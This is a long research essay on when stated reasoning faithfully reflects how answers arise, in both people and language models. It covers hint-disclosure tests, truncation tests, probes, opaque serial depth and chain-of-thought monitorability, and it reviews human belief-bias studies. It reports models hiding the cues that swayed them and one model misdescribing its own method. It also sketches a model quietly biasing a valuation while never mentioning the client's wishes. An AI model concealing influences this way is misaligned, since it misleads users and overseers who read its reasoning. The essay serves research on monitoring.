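# Why the Faithfulness of Reasoning Might Vary Across Tasks in Humans and Language Models

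## What it means for stated reasoning to be faithful, and how it is tested

People and language models both give reasons for their answers, and those reasons sometimes misdescribe what produced the answer. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades, through experiments on rationalisation and on how accurately people report their own thinking. AI researchers began studying it in language models in the early 2020s, once models routinely wrote out their reasoning. They call reasoning *faithful* when it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. Psychologists and AI researchers have not settled whether faithfulness depends on the kind of task.

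Suppose a person and a model each answer two questions and give a paragraph of reasons for each answer. The first is a logic puzzle: if all flowers need water and roses need water, does it follow that roses are flowers? It does not, because dogs also need water and the same reasoning would make them flowers. The second is an everyday judgement about whether a friend who has left a message unanswered for a week is annoyed or just busy. The reasons given for the logic answer are not necessarily the more trustworthy record of how an answer came about, even though logic has rules that a writer can follow on the page. Someone who accepts the conclusion because roses really are flowers can still write a paragraph that looks like logic.

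A language model usually states its reasons in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. Early models wrote one when a user prompted them to think step by step. Developers train a *reasoning model* with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, until it habitually writes a long chain of thought before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training typically rewards the final answer and leaves the reasoning text unsupervised, so training changes the text only insofar as the text contributes to a rewarded answer. The paper examines this because developers want to catch misbehaviour by reading chains of thought. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour that way.

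*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness, which is that an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg contrasted this with plausibility, meaning how convincing the explanation is to a human. Readers cannot judge faithfulness just by reading the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it.

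Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation loses some information, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They preferred to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model on a particular task, and they suggested that some tasks might allow sufficiently faithful explanations but not others.

### Dependence and disclosure

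Accuracy about a process covers two things that researchers measure separately. *Dependence* means that the answer would change if someone altered or removed the stated reasoning. *Disclosure* means that the stated reasoning names the factors that influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists both among its conditions for a faithful chain of thought, calling them "causal dependence" and "completeness". *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) divides the existing tests of whole chains in much the same way, into those that show whether the text mediates the answer and those that show whether it omits an influential part of the prompt.

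A decision can depend on stated reasoning that omits something that influenced it. For example, a manager might score job candidates on a sheet and hire whoever scores highest. Changing the scores would change who gets hired, so the decision depends on the sheet. But if she raised one candidate's score because they had attended the same school, the sheet wouldn't show that. Stated reasoning can also be accurate without affecting the decision. A quiz contestant might say she picked Lagos as the larger city because she had heard of it. That could be her true reason, even though she would have picked Lagos without saying so.

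Models show both patterns. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and measured, after each step of reasoning, the probability that the model gave to its eventual answer. One small model, trained on the outputs of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, behaved like the manager on commonsense questions. Its confidence in the cued answer climbed as it reasoned, but its reasoning never credited the cue. The reasoning model QwQ-32B behaved more like the contestant on graduate-level science questions. When its chain of thought credited the cue, its confidence in the cued answer was already high before the first step and stayed roughly flat. A single faithfulness score would hide this difference, and a model's reasoning on a task could easily score well on one part of faithfulness and badly on the other.

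The distinction between dependence and disclosure also helps with *post-hoc rationalisation*, which means producing reasons for an answer that was already settled on other grounds. Such reasons fail on dependence by definition, but they may or may not fail on disclosure. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) say in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning can be post-hoc and still faithful.

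### Biased reasoning and misreported reasoning

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because it is not. Much of the work on models calls it a content effect. It differs from unfaithfulness, though the two are easily confused. Someone who says of the roses "it's true, so I accept it" has made a logical error but has reported their reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues likewise do not strictly require a model's faithful chain of thought to be logically sound, since the model itself may have reasoned badly.

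| | The stated reasons name what moved the answer | The stated reasons leave it out or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| **Biased answer** | "Roses are flowers, so I accept the argument." Faithful. | "The premises prove it", from someone who accepted it because roses are flowers. Misreported. |
| **Unbiased answer** | "Dogs need water too, so this proves nothing", from someone who rejected it on that ground. Faithful. | A correct sum, worked out by one method and described as another. Misreported. |

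The correct sum in the table comes from a real case in earlier interpretability work, which Barez and colleagues recount. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its internal activity combined a sort of lookup table for rough magnitudes ("something near 36" plus "something near 60") with other features for addition. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model incorrectly described using the schoolbook method of carrying digits, even though nothing had biased the answer.

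The vocabulary in this literature can mislead. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) use "biased reasoning" for biased answers whose explanations omit the bias, which is only one cell of the table. Their main metric measures only bias, as how much more often a model picks a particular wrong option when the prompt contains a cue favouring it. Treating that as a measure of unfaithfulness also requires that models hardly ever mention the cue. They checked 1,040 answers to prompts with such cues by hand and found no mentions for most kinds of cue. For the two exceptions, the older model GPT-3.5 mentioned the cue 4% of the time.

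Training can change bias and misreporting separately, which is good evidence that they are different things. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on prompts that contained a cue, paired with reasoning the model had written without one. The excess of answers following a user's suggestion fell from 23% to 3%, but the model didn't mention the suggestion more often; mentions fell from 4% to none. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, targeted misreporting instead. They rewarded chains of thought that let a second model predict what the first would have answered without the cue, and deliberately took no view on whether the model should rely on the cue. A monitor reading the reasoning improved by 35 points at detecting the cue's influence, though they note that the trained model may defer to a supposed Stanford professor as much as before.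 Dhoot, in a 2026 forum post covering 11 models, also reports how often models follow a cue separately from how often they conceal having followed it.

Experiments on human belief bias mostly record which arguments people accept, so they can show that an answer is biased but not whether the person's explanation would have mentioned the bias.

### The four tests

The *cue test* measures how often a model's chain of thought discloses a hint that influenced its answer. An experimenter asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The experimenter, or more often a second language model acting as judge, then looks in the chain of thought for an acknowledgement of the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer that come with such an acknowledgement.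 Some experimenters count any mention of the hint, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues require the text to give it as a reason for the answer.

The test goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. In one version, as Chua and colleagues (Turpin among them) describe it, the prompt opened with several example questions whose correct answer was always option (A). Models then drifted towards (A) on a new question and wrote reasoning about its subject matter that supported (A). According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 never mentioned the pattern. Those models are long obsolete and the figures are dated, but most later work on disclosure still follows this design. The experiment showed that models gave biased answers without disclosing the bias, but it did not show that the written reasoning had no effect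 on the answers, because the pattern could have steered the reasoning and the reasoning could then have led to (A).

Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning models and compared it to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) used different questions, hints and judging methods and found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. It also found that the rate depends heavily on which text is judged. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in 0.0% of the final answers that followed. Researchers dispute how to interpret such rates. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a missing mention may only mean the account is incomplete,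 and Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows that the rate changes with the classifier.

Lanham and colleagues describe two tests of whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning, the *truncation test* and the *inserted-error test*. In the truncation test, they cut a chain of thought after every sentence, from an empty chain up to the full text, and had the model answer from each fragment. If the model gives the same answer with the empty chain as with the complete one, the reasoning probably had little effect on the answer.

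In the inserted-error test, the experimenters changed one step of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of all Huhulians own at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. When the experimenters changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Because the answer changed after the error was inserted, it depended on the written reasoning.

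An answer that survives an inserted error is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model reached the right answer without using the damaged reasoning in 94.5% of cases, and only 1.6% of the continuations contained an explicit correction, so most of the surviving answers on these problems did not come from explicit corrections. Neither of these two tests checks whether the reasoning discloses what influenced it, so a chain of thought could pass both and still omit the hint that guided it.

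*Early decoding* means reading a model's eventual answer from its internal activity before the text states it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's activations partway through its reasoning. They compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when forced to stop and choose at the same point, and with the prediction of a second model given only the text so far. When the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, they call the intervening text performative. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies a probe just before the reasoning begins. It subtracts the average activation on questions the model will answer "no" from the average on those it will answer "yes". It then scores a new question by how closely its activation aligns with that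 difference.

This bears mainly on dependence, since an answer already fixed cannot depend on later steps, and on one narrow kind of disclosure, whether the text reveals how confident the model already is. But an answer that a probe can read early may not be fixed. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, looked at the moment just before a model named a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. One probe could read the name about to appear with 96.6% accuracy, while a second probe, trained on the final answer, reached only 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. With a different model, task and probe, the final answer was the easier of the two to read. A readable answer is therefore some evidence that the model has reached a decision, but the probe might only be detecting the next word.

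### What "formal" bundles together

*Formal tasks*, such as arithmetic, algebra and syllogisms, can be solved with explicit rules. *Commonsense tasks* require everyday knowledge and judgement, and *recall tasks* require remembering a fact. The boundaries are not always firm, because the same argument can be judged by its formal validity or its everyday acceptability. For example, standard logics of obligation allow the step from "you ought to post the letter" to "you ought to post the letter or burn it", but hardly anyone would accept it in conversation. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) classifies arguments separately by each standard and reports that reasoning models do markedly worse on those that meet only one.

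The idea that formal tasks produce more faithful reasoning has some early support. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that a model's answers depended most on its written reasoning for an algebra set and a logic set. They suggested that logical tasks may make it clearer that the answer should follow from the text, or that the model may have been unable to do those tasks without writing. The second explanation concerns *unaided ability*, meaning what a model can answer correctly with no written reasoning. A *necessity score* measures how much writing helps, as accuracy with written reasoning minus accuracy when the model must answer at once. On the algebra set, accuracy rose from 28% to 43% with written reasoning, a necessity score of 15 points. On the easiest science set, accuracy was 96% either way.

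So "formal" covers several properties. A typical formal task has many interdependent steps, an answer that anyone can check, a result about which people have little prior opinion, and some particular level of difficulty. These properties can vary separately from one task to another.

| Task | Many dependent steps | Checkable answer | Strong prior opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 36 and 59 | No | Yes | No |
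| A long algebra problem | Yes | Yes | No |
| The argument about roses | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same argument with invented words | No | Yes | No |
| Naming the capital of Australia | No | Yes | Often (Sydney) |
| Guessing why a friend is silent | No | Rarely | Often |

The table has no column for difficulty because difficulty depends on both the task and the person or model attempting it. A small model may need to write out a sum that is trivial for a large one. Each property in the table gives a different reason to expect faithful reasoning. When later steps depend on earlier ones, intermediate results have to be written down. When answers can be checked, it is easy to reward a model for being right, whether or not its reasoning is convincing. People and models with weak prior opinions have less to defend by rationalising.

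Comparisons between datasets usually vary several of these at once. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mostly chose their "soft" reasoning tasks from those where earlier work had found little benefit from a chain of thought, so their commonsense questions were in effect selected for low necessity. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the share of answers that followed an inserted error rose from 3.9% to 40.9% across three datasets as accuracy fell from 86.5% to 57.9%. Difficulty may explain the rise, but the arithmetic set was also the only one where the errors were altered numbers, and the paper presents the comparison only as supporting evidence. Still, the lowest figure came from school arithmetic, which is about as formal as a task can be, so formality alone cannot make answers depend on the stated reasoning.

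### Four accounts

There are four competing accounts of why faithfulness might vary. The necessity account, which Korbak and colleagues proposed for models, is that reasoning is faithful when the person or model cannot do the task without it. On the intuition account, fast *intuitive* thinking that needs little working memory (Type 1) determines the answer, and slow, stepwise *deliberative* thinking (Type 2) mostly justifies it afterwards. On the audience account, whoever will read or reward the stated reasoning shapes it, which for a model means its training. On the separate-causes account, the human and model patterns look alike but have different explanations.

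## The view that reasoning is faithful where the task cannot be done without it

Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. Someone who does it on paper writes down the partial products because she needs them, so the page shows how she got the answer even if she never meant to explain it. The necessity account extends this to stated reasoning in general, and it has four premises:

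1. An answerer can do only so many dependent steps unaided, where a dependent step is one that needs the result of an earlier step.
2. Some tasks take more dependent steps than that.
3. On those tasks, the answerer has to put intermediate results into the stated reasoning and pick them up again from there.
4. A reader can understand that text.

If all four hold, a reader can see from the text how the answerer got from the question to the answer. Korbak and colleagues call the version for models the "externalized reasoning property". Formal tasks tend to share several properties, but on this account only the number of dependent steps affects faithfulness, so the reasoning for a short sum would be no more likely to be faithful than the reasoning for a trivia question.

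### Why a model has to write things down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a fixed stack of layers to produce one new token. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out in one pass. A longer prompt lets the model do more computation in parallel but doesn't add layers. After each pass, the model adds the new token to the text and starts again from the bottom layer. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes.

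A puzzle from Dhoot's forum post shows the difference this makes. The model starts with 3. In each of three rounds, it multiplies its number by 83, adds 15 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The rounds leave 70, 5 and 42. A model that has written "70" can read it back and use all its layers for the second round, while a model that must answer at once has to fit all three rounds into a single pass.

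A model only has to retrieve one fact to name the capital of Australia. It might first write a paragraph about the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, but it could have answered "Canberra" without that paragraph. The necessity account therefore gives no reason to expect the paragraph to describe how the model found the answer.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a version of this for arithmetic with remainders. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, however it is trained, cannot evaluate all such expressions without writing out intermediate steps, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression. But a five-layer transformer can solve an expression of any length by writing out the solution one operation at a time in ordinary mathematical notation. The impossibility result assumes a widely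 believed but unproven conjecture, roughly that circuits of fixed depth can't do everything that circuits of slowly growing depth can.

The problems a transformer can solve also depend on how many steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A sentence or two of explanation before an answer may therefore contribute very little to that answer. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that updates its state after each symbol it reads. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A recent survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), still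 places transformers without a chain of thought within the fixed-depth class.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many steps small transformers can track without writing. Their task amounts to following an object through a series of rotations and naming which of 60 orientations it ends in. The order of the rotations matters, so counting them isn't enough. Without writing, a two-layer model kept track for about 8 rotations, a four-layer model for about 30 and an eight-layer model for about 110. Four-layer models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved every length tested, up to 128. Accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters replaced that text with filler. Models that wrote down only some of the orientations never rose above chance.

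The limit applies to steps that must happen in sequence, not to the total amount of work. Adding a thousand numbers takes 999 additions, but a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Even Dhoot's puzzle has a shortcut, because two repetitions of "multiply and add" are equivalent to one repetition with different constants. A model that used this could combine eight repetitions in three rounds of doubling. Models don't necessarily learn such shortcuts. On an easier version of the rotation task, where a fixed-depth circuit could in theory answer every question, He and colleagues' trained models got only a quarter right without writing. So whether a model can do a task unaided depends on its training as well as its architecture.

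### How much a model can do between tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify the architectural limit as *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person could read, such as a written token. They count operations that take at most two inputs, so adding four numbers has a depth of two. The depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. Most of this depth is arithmetic inside matrix multiplications, so these figures aren't counts of reasoning steps.

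Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model's internal state, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers and a width of 4,096, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the width adds only about 5%. Depth has grown slowly in open models, and none that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have mostly given models more sequential computation by letting them write more.

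Other designs could undermine the argument. Some experimental models feed their internal state back into the bottom layer instead of writing a token, which multiplies their opaque depth by the number of times they do it. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than its predecessors. They think greater depth may be a significant reason, but the cause is unclear, and OpenAI's chief scientist says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

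The measure also depends on a judgement about what people can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) covers a model that drafts a block of text and revises it in up to 48 passes. If the intermediate drafts count as readable, the model's depth is only 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they don't, its depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

### The necessity score

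The theory says little about which everyday tasks are beyond a particular model. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated when one such proof would start to apply to a model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt would need a number of tokens with more than 10³⁴ digits. Researchers therefore estimate unaided ability by experiment, using the necessity score. For one small model on school arithmetic, Kurtulush's figures give:

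necessity score = 91.1% (with written reasoning) − 23.1% (at once) = 68.0 points

The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from 2024, on all five benchmarks Kurtulush used. For every benchmark except the programming one, answering "at once" meant answering within 32 or 64 tokens.

| Benchmark | At once | With written reasoning | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 23.1% | 91.1% | 68.0 |
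| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.8% | 84.3% | 67.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74.1% | 78.7% | 4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% | 45.7% | −28.7 |

The low scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge don't prove that those questions need little computation, because the model may have seen them in training and memorised the answers. The programming score is also hard to interpret because a program is itself a sequence of written steps, so the model was never really answering immediately.

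Older evidence shows the same split across many more tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers in *To CoT or not to CoT?* Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with written reasoning and 56.1% without. They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found almost no gain on commonsense questions. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. The sizes of the gains are dated, because the work was done before reasoning models were common and most of the models wrote out reasoning because a prompt told them to.

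Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, such as turning a word problem into a short program, from carrying out the plan. On many datasets, a plan alone didn't account for most of the gain, and models did much better when they also wrote out the execution. The necessity account would predict this, because intermediate results accumulate during execution. It also suggests that a model can often choose its approach with little or no writing.

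### Why an accuracy gain is not yet faithfulness

A positive necessity score means that writing helped, but the help need not have come from what the text says. He and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, reproduced some of the gains of a chain of thought. Filler lets a transformer do more computation in parallel, though not more sequential steps, so it can improve an answer without explaining it.

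Chain of thought may also help by splitting one large choice into several smaller ones, rather than by overcoming a limit on sequential steps. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering as choosing among N options. They argue that the error grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d reflects how many independent ways the inputs can vary. If d is 2, choosing directly among 100 answers gives an error proportional to 100, while choosing one of ten groups and then one of ten answers within it gives an error proportional to 10 + 10 = 20. On this explanation, the model could have answered directly, only less reliably, so a large gain from chain of thought doesn't prove that the model couldn't do the task without it.

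The score is also an average. Qwen-2.5-7B could answer nearly a quarter of the arithmetic questions immediately, so it may not have needed its written steps on those questions. A score near zero doesn't prove unfaithfulness either, because a model may be like the quiz contestant who picked Lagos.

Removing the reasoning after a model has written it tests more directly whether the model depends on it. When He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B with filler, its accuracy on competition mathematics problems fell by 82 points. But much of that effect could come from the model copying an answer it had already written. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the sentence with the answer was still there. Truncating the reasoning gives better evidence of how the answer arose. With half of the reasoning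 kept, the model got 33.3% of the problems right, and the kept text already contained the answer to 38.3% of them. With three quarters kept, the figures were 60.0% and 68.3%. More answers appeared as the reasoning went on, which fits the idea that the model was working them out there.

### Working memory in people

Psychologists often define deliberative thinking by its dependence on working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is attending to. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, used the same idea, which they called short-term memory, to explain when people can report their own thinking. In their model, a person who thinks aloud puts into words whatever passes through this store. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 in her head might say "340, 68, 408". Each number was in her short-term memory when she said it, so she didn't have to guess what her steps were.

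Ericsson and Simon argued that inaccurate reports come from asking people about things they never attended to, so that they infer an answer instead of remembering one. This often happens when an experimenter asks for motives, or asks "How did you do these tasks?" after a long series of trials. Practice also makes reporting harder. As a process becomes automatic, fewer of its intermediate stages reach short-term memory, and eventually there may be none to report. For example, someone who has memorised that 17 × 24 is 408 doesn't need to work out 17 × 20 = 340 first, so they have no such step to report.

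Even then, they didn't take people's word for it. If someone just answers yes when asked whether he used subgoals to solve a problem, that is weak evidence that he did. If he immediately names particular subgoals, and these fit the problem and the other evidence about how he solved it, his report is much harder to explain unless he remembers using them.

A model writing a chain of thought is more like a person doing long multiplication on paper than a person thinking aloud. A person's intermediate results pass through short-term memory whether or not she speaks, so she could do the same sum silently. Her report can be accurate even though her answer doesn't depend on it. A transformer, however, uses the written text as its working memory. The argument therefore supports the claim that people who think aloud disclose their reasoning, and the claim that a model's answer depends on what it writes.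 It supports the claim that models disclose their reasoning only if the text is also legible.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's thinking may appear in its text. One is *necessity*, meaning the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. The other is *propensity*, meaning it could work silently but tends to write its reasoning out anyway. They consider propensity less robust, and say it is unclear how much of the monitorability seen so far comes from each.

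Dhoot uses a related distinction from Scott Emmons and colleagues. A chain of thought is *computation* if the model works out the answer in the text, and *rationalisation* if the text justifies an answer the model has already reached. When a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, at least some of the computation must happen in the text. But a model may also work out an answer in the text out of habit, so unnecessary reasoning isn't always rationalisation.

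Dhoot's results suggest that this habit is strong in current models. He hid a pointer to a wrong answer inside small puzzles, including the one with remainders, and scored how much each model needed a chain of thought to solve each kind of puzzle. The scores varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing out the steps, while most of the others could not. Only two models needed a chain of thought for simple elimination puzzles. When models followed the hidden pointer, they concealed it less than 30% of the time in every combination of model and puzzle, and concealment had little or no correlation with the necessity score. Models often showed their working when they didn't need to. Dhoot warns that this openness could disappear if developers trained models against monitors, and necessity offers no protection on tasks that a model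 can do without writing out its reasoning.

### Legibility and influences that need no computing

A chain of thought can be necessary for a task without being readable to people. The proofs by He and colleagues apply to any text the model can use, including text that means nothing to a person. Chains of thought can still be expected to be readable because models first learn to predict human writing, so they tend to use words much as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think reinforcement learning has so far affected how models use words less than the original training did, but that a much larger amount of it might have more effect. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as readable for their measure even if training has garbled it, because they want a figure that developers can calculate before training begins. A low opaque depth therefore doesn't establish that anyone will understand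 the text.

Even clear text may not record the methods a model used to reach its results. In the remainder puzzle, "70" followed by "5" shows which intermediate values the model used, but not how it got from one to the other. When Claude added 36 and 59, it described the wrong method for a single short step. The necessity argument does not rule out this kind of error, because a model can do the whole step between tokens.

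A more serious weakness is that the argument covers only influences that themselves need computing. Suppose a model has to value a company and is told that the client hopes for a high figure. The valuation may take dozens of dependent steps that the model has to write out, but choosing a discount rate of 6% instead of 8% takes almost no computing and raises the result. The model could write "assume a rate of 6%", do every later calculation correctly and never mention the client. Like the hiring manager's score sheet, the written reasoning would determine the result and still hide the bias. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks the text may contain only harmless-looking reasoning.

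So whether a model discloses an influence depends on how much computing the influence requires, not how much the task requires. Dhoot's data support this. On graduate-level science questions, all 11 models followed simple hints without mentioning them at a rate 3 to 38 percentage points higher than the rate at which they would have picked the same answers with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the largest difference. When models had to do a calculation to decode the hint, the largest difference was 5 points.

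## The view that intuition settles the answer and reasoning defends it

The necessity argument doesn't cover influences that require no computation, and a person's existing opinion is one of the most common of these. Someone who already believes a conclusion can agree with it without working anything out. On the intuition account, fast, intuitive thinking usually supplies an answer before any reasoning begins, and the slower thinking people describe afterwards mostly defends it. Such reasons fail on dependence because the answer came first, and they also fail on disclosure if the person presents them as what led to the answer.

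The evidence comes mainly from experiments on people, and much of it from short logic problems.

### A believable argument that proves nothing

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The argument about roses fails this standard:

- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- So roses are flowers.

All three statements are true, which makes the flaw easy to miss. According to the first premise, flowers are among the things that need water. According to the second, roses are too, but that leaves open whether roses are flowers. Replacing roses with dogs keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false, so the form is invalid whatever words are used.

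Swapping the second premise with the conclusion makes the argument valid. If all flowers need water and roses are flowers, then roses must need water. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) used swaps like this to turn "conflict" problems, where belief and logic support different answers, into "no-conflict" problems with nearly the same wording.

Someone who accepts the invalid version may have misread a premise rather than been swayed by belief. If they took "all flowers need water" to also mean that everything that needs water is a flower, the conclusion does follow. Revlin and colleagues argued in the 1970s and 1980s that misreadings of this kind could explain much of the apparent belief bias. Experimenters therefore need arguments that people can't misread this way.

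### What people accepted and what they said

Psychologists had reported belief bias since the 1920s, but in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) considered most of the earlier studies open to criticism. They used premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some C are B", which stay true when their terms are swapped. In their first experiment, 24 students each read four short passages written like newspaper articles. One passage stated that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. The experimenters asked whether it followed that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs.

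The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If every highly trained dog worked for the police, alongside some vicious dogs with less training, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false. But the conclusion is plainly true in real life, and students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 92% of the time, exactly as often as valid ones with believable conclusions. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of argument in all three experiments.

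| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

A believable conclusion raised acceptance more when the argument was invalid. The increase was 46 points for valid arguments and 84 for invalid ones in the first experiment, 24 and 53 in the second, and 38 and 61 in the third. Validity also affected acceptance, mostly when the conclusion was unbelievable.

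The second experiment also checked whether asking for reasons had created the bias. Some students explained their answers afterwards, some thought aloud while deciding, and some said nothing, but all the groups showed the same pattern. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that people should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage, but people still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Evans, Handley and Bacon found a similar result with "if … then" statements in *Reasoning under time pressure*. People drew fewer inferences from statements they disbelieved, and telling them to assume the statements were true did not weaken the effect.

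Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two main explanations for the larger effect on invalid arguments. On the "selective scrutiny" explanation, people look at the conclusion and only bother with the logic if they find it unbelievable. On the "misinterpreted necessity" explanation, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The premises about dogs neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out, so someone might consider them properly, find that they leave the matter open, and go with what they believe. (A further possibility, which Trippas, Handley and Verde discuss in *The SDT model of belief bias*, is that belief only makes people readier to say yes.)

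The choice between these explanations affects how far to trust people's reasons. Under selective scrutiny, someone who accepts a believable conclusion and then cites the premises is rationalising, because they never used the premises. Under misinterpreted necessity, the premises did help them decide. The spoken records from 1983 count somewhat against selective scrutiny. If people mainly checked the conclusions they disbelieved, they should have gone on from the conclusion to the premises far more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They did so 31% of the time for unbelievable conclusions and 27% for believable ones, a difference Evans and colleagues considered too small to explain the pattern of answers.

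The same records give the best evidence on whether people's reasons matched their reasoning. Evans and colleagues sorted the think-aloud records of 48 people by what each person mentioned and in what order. People mentioned only the conclusion on about 40% of problems, and worked from a premise towards the conclusion on about a quarter. The table shows how often people followed belief when it conflicted with logic.

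| What the person mentioned | Valid but unbelievable | Invalid but believable |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conclusion | 70% | 73% |
| The conclusion, then a premise | 48% | 78% |
| A premise, then the conclusion | 30% | 54% |

People who started from the premises followed belief least, so their reports were evidence of how they had reasoned. The evidence is even clearer for six people in the second experiment who accepted an argument that was both invalid and unbelievable, since neither logic nor belief can explain their answer. All six mentioned both premises, and none brought in irrelevant information. They probably reasoned from the premises and made a mistake. If so, their reports were faithful even though their answers were wrong.

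Other records look more like rationalisation. People who mentioned only the conclusion followed belief 70% and 73% of the time when logic opposed it, but 86% and 98% of the time when logic agreed with it. The premises therefore influenced these people's answers without being mentioned. People also brought in irrelevant information more often when they had a weaker case. Across the three experiments, those who accepted a believable conclusion brought in such information 47% of the time when the argument was valid and 60% of the time when it was invalid.

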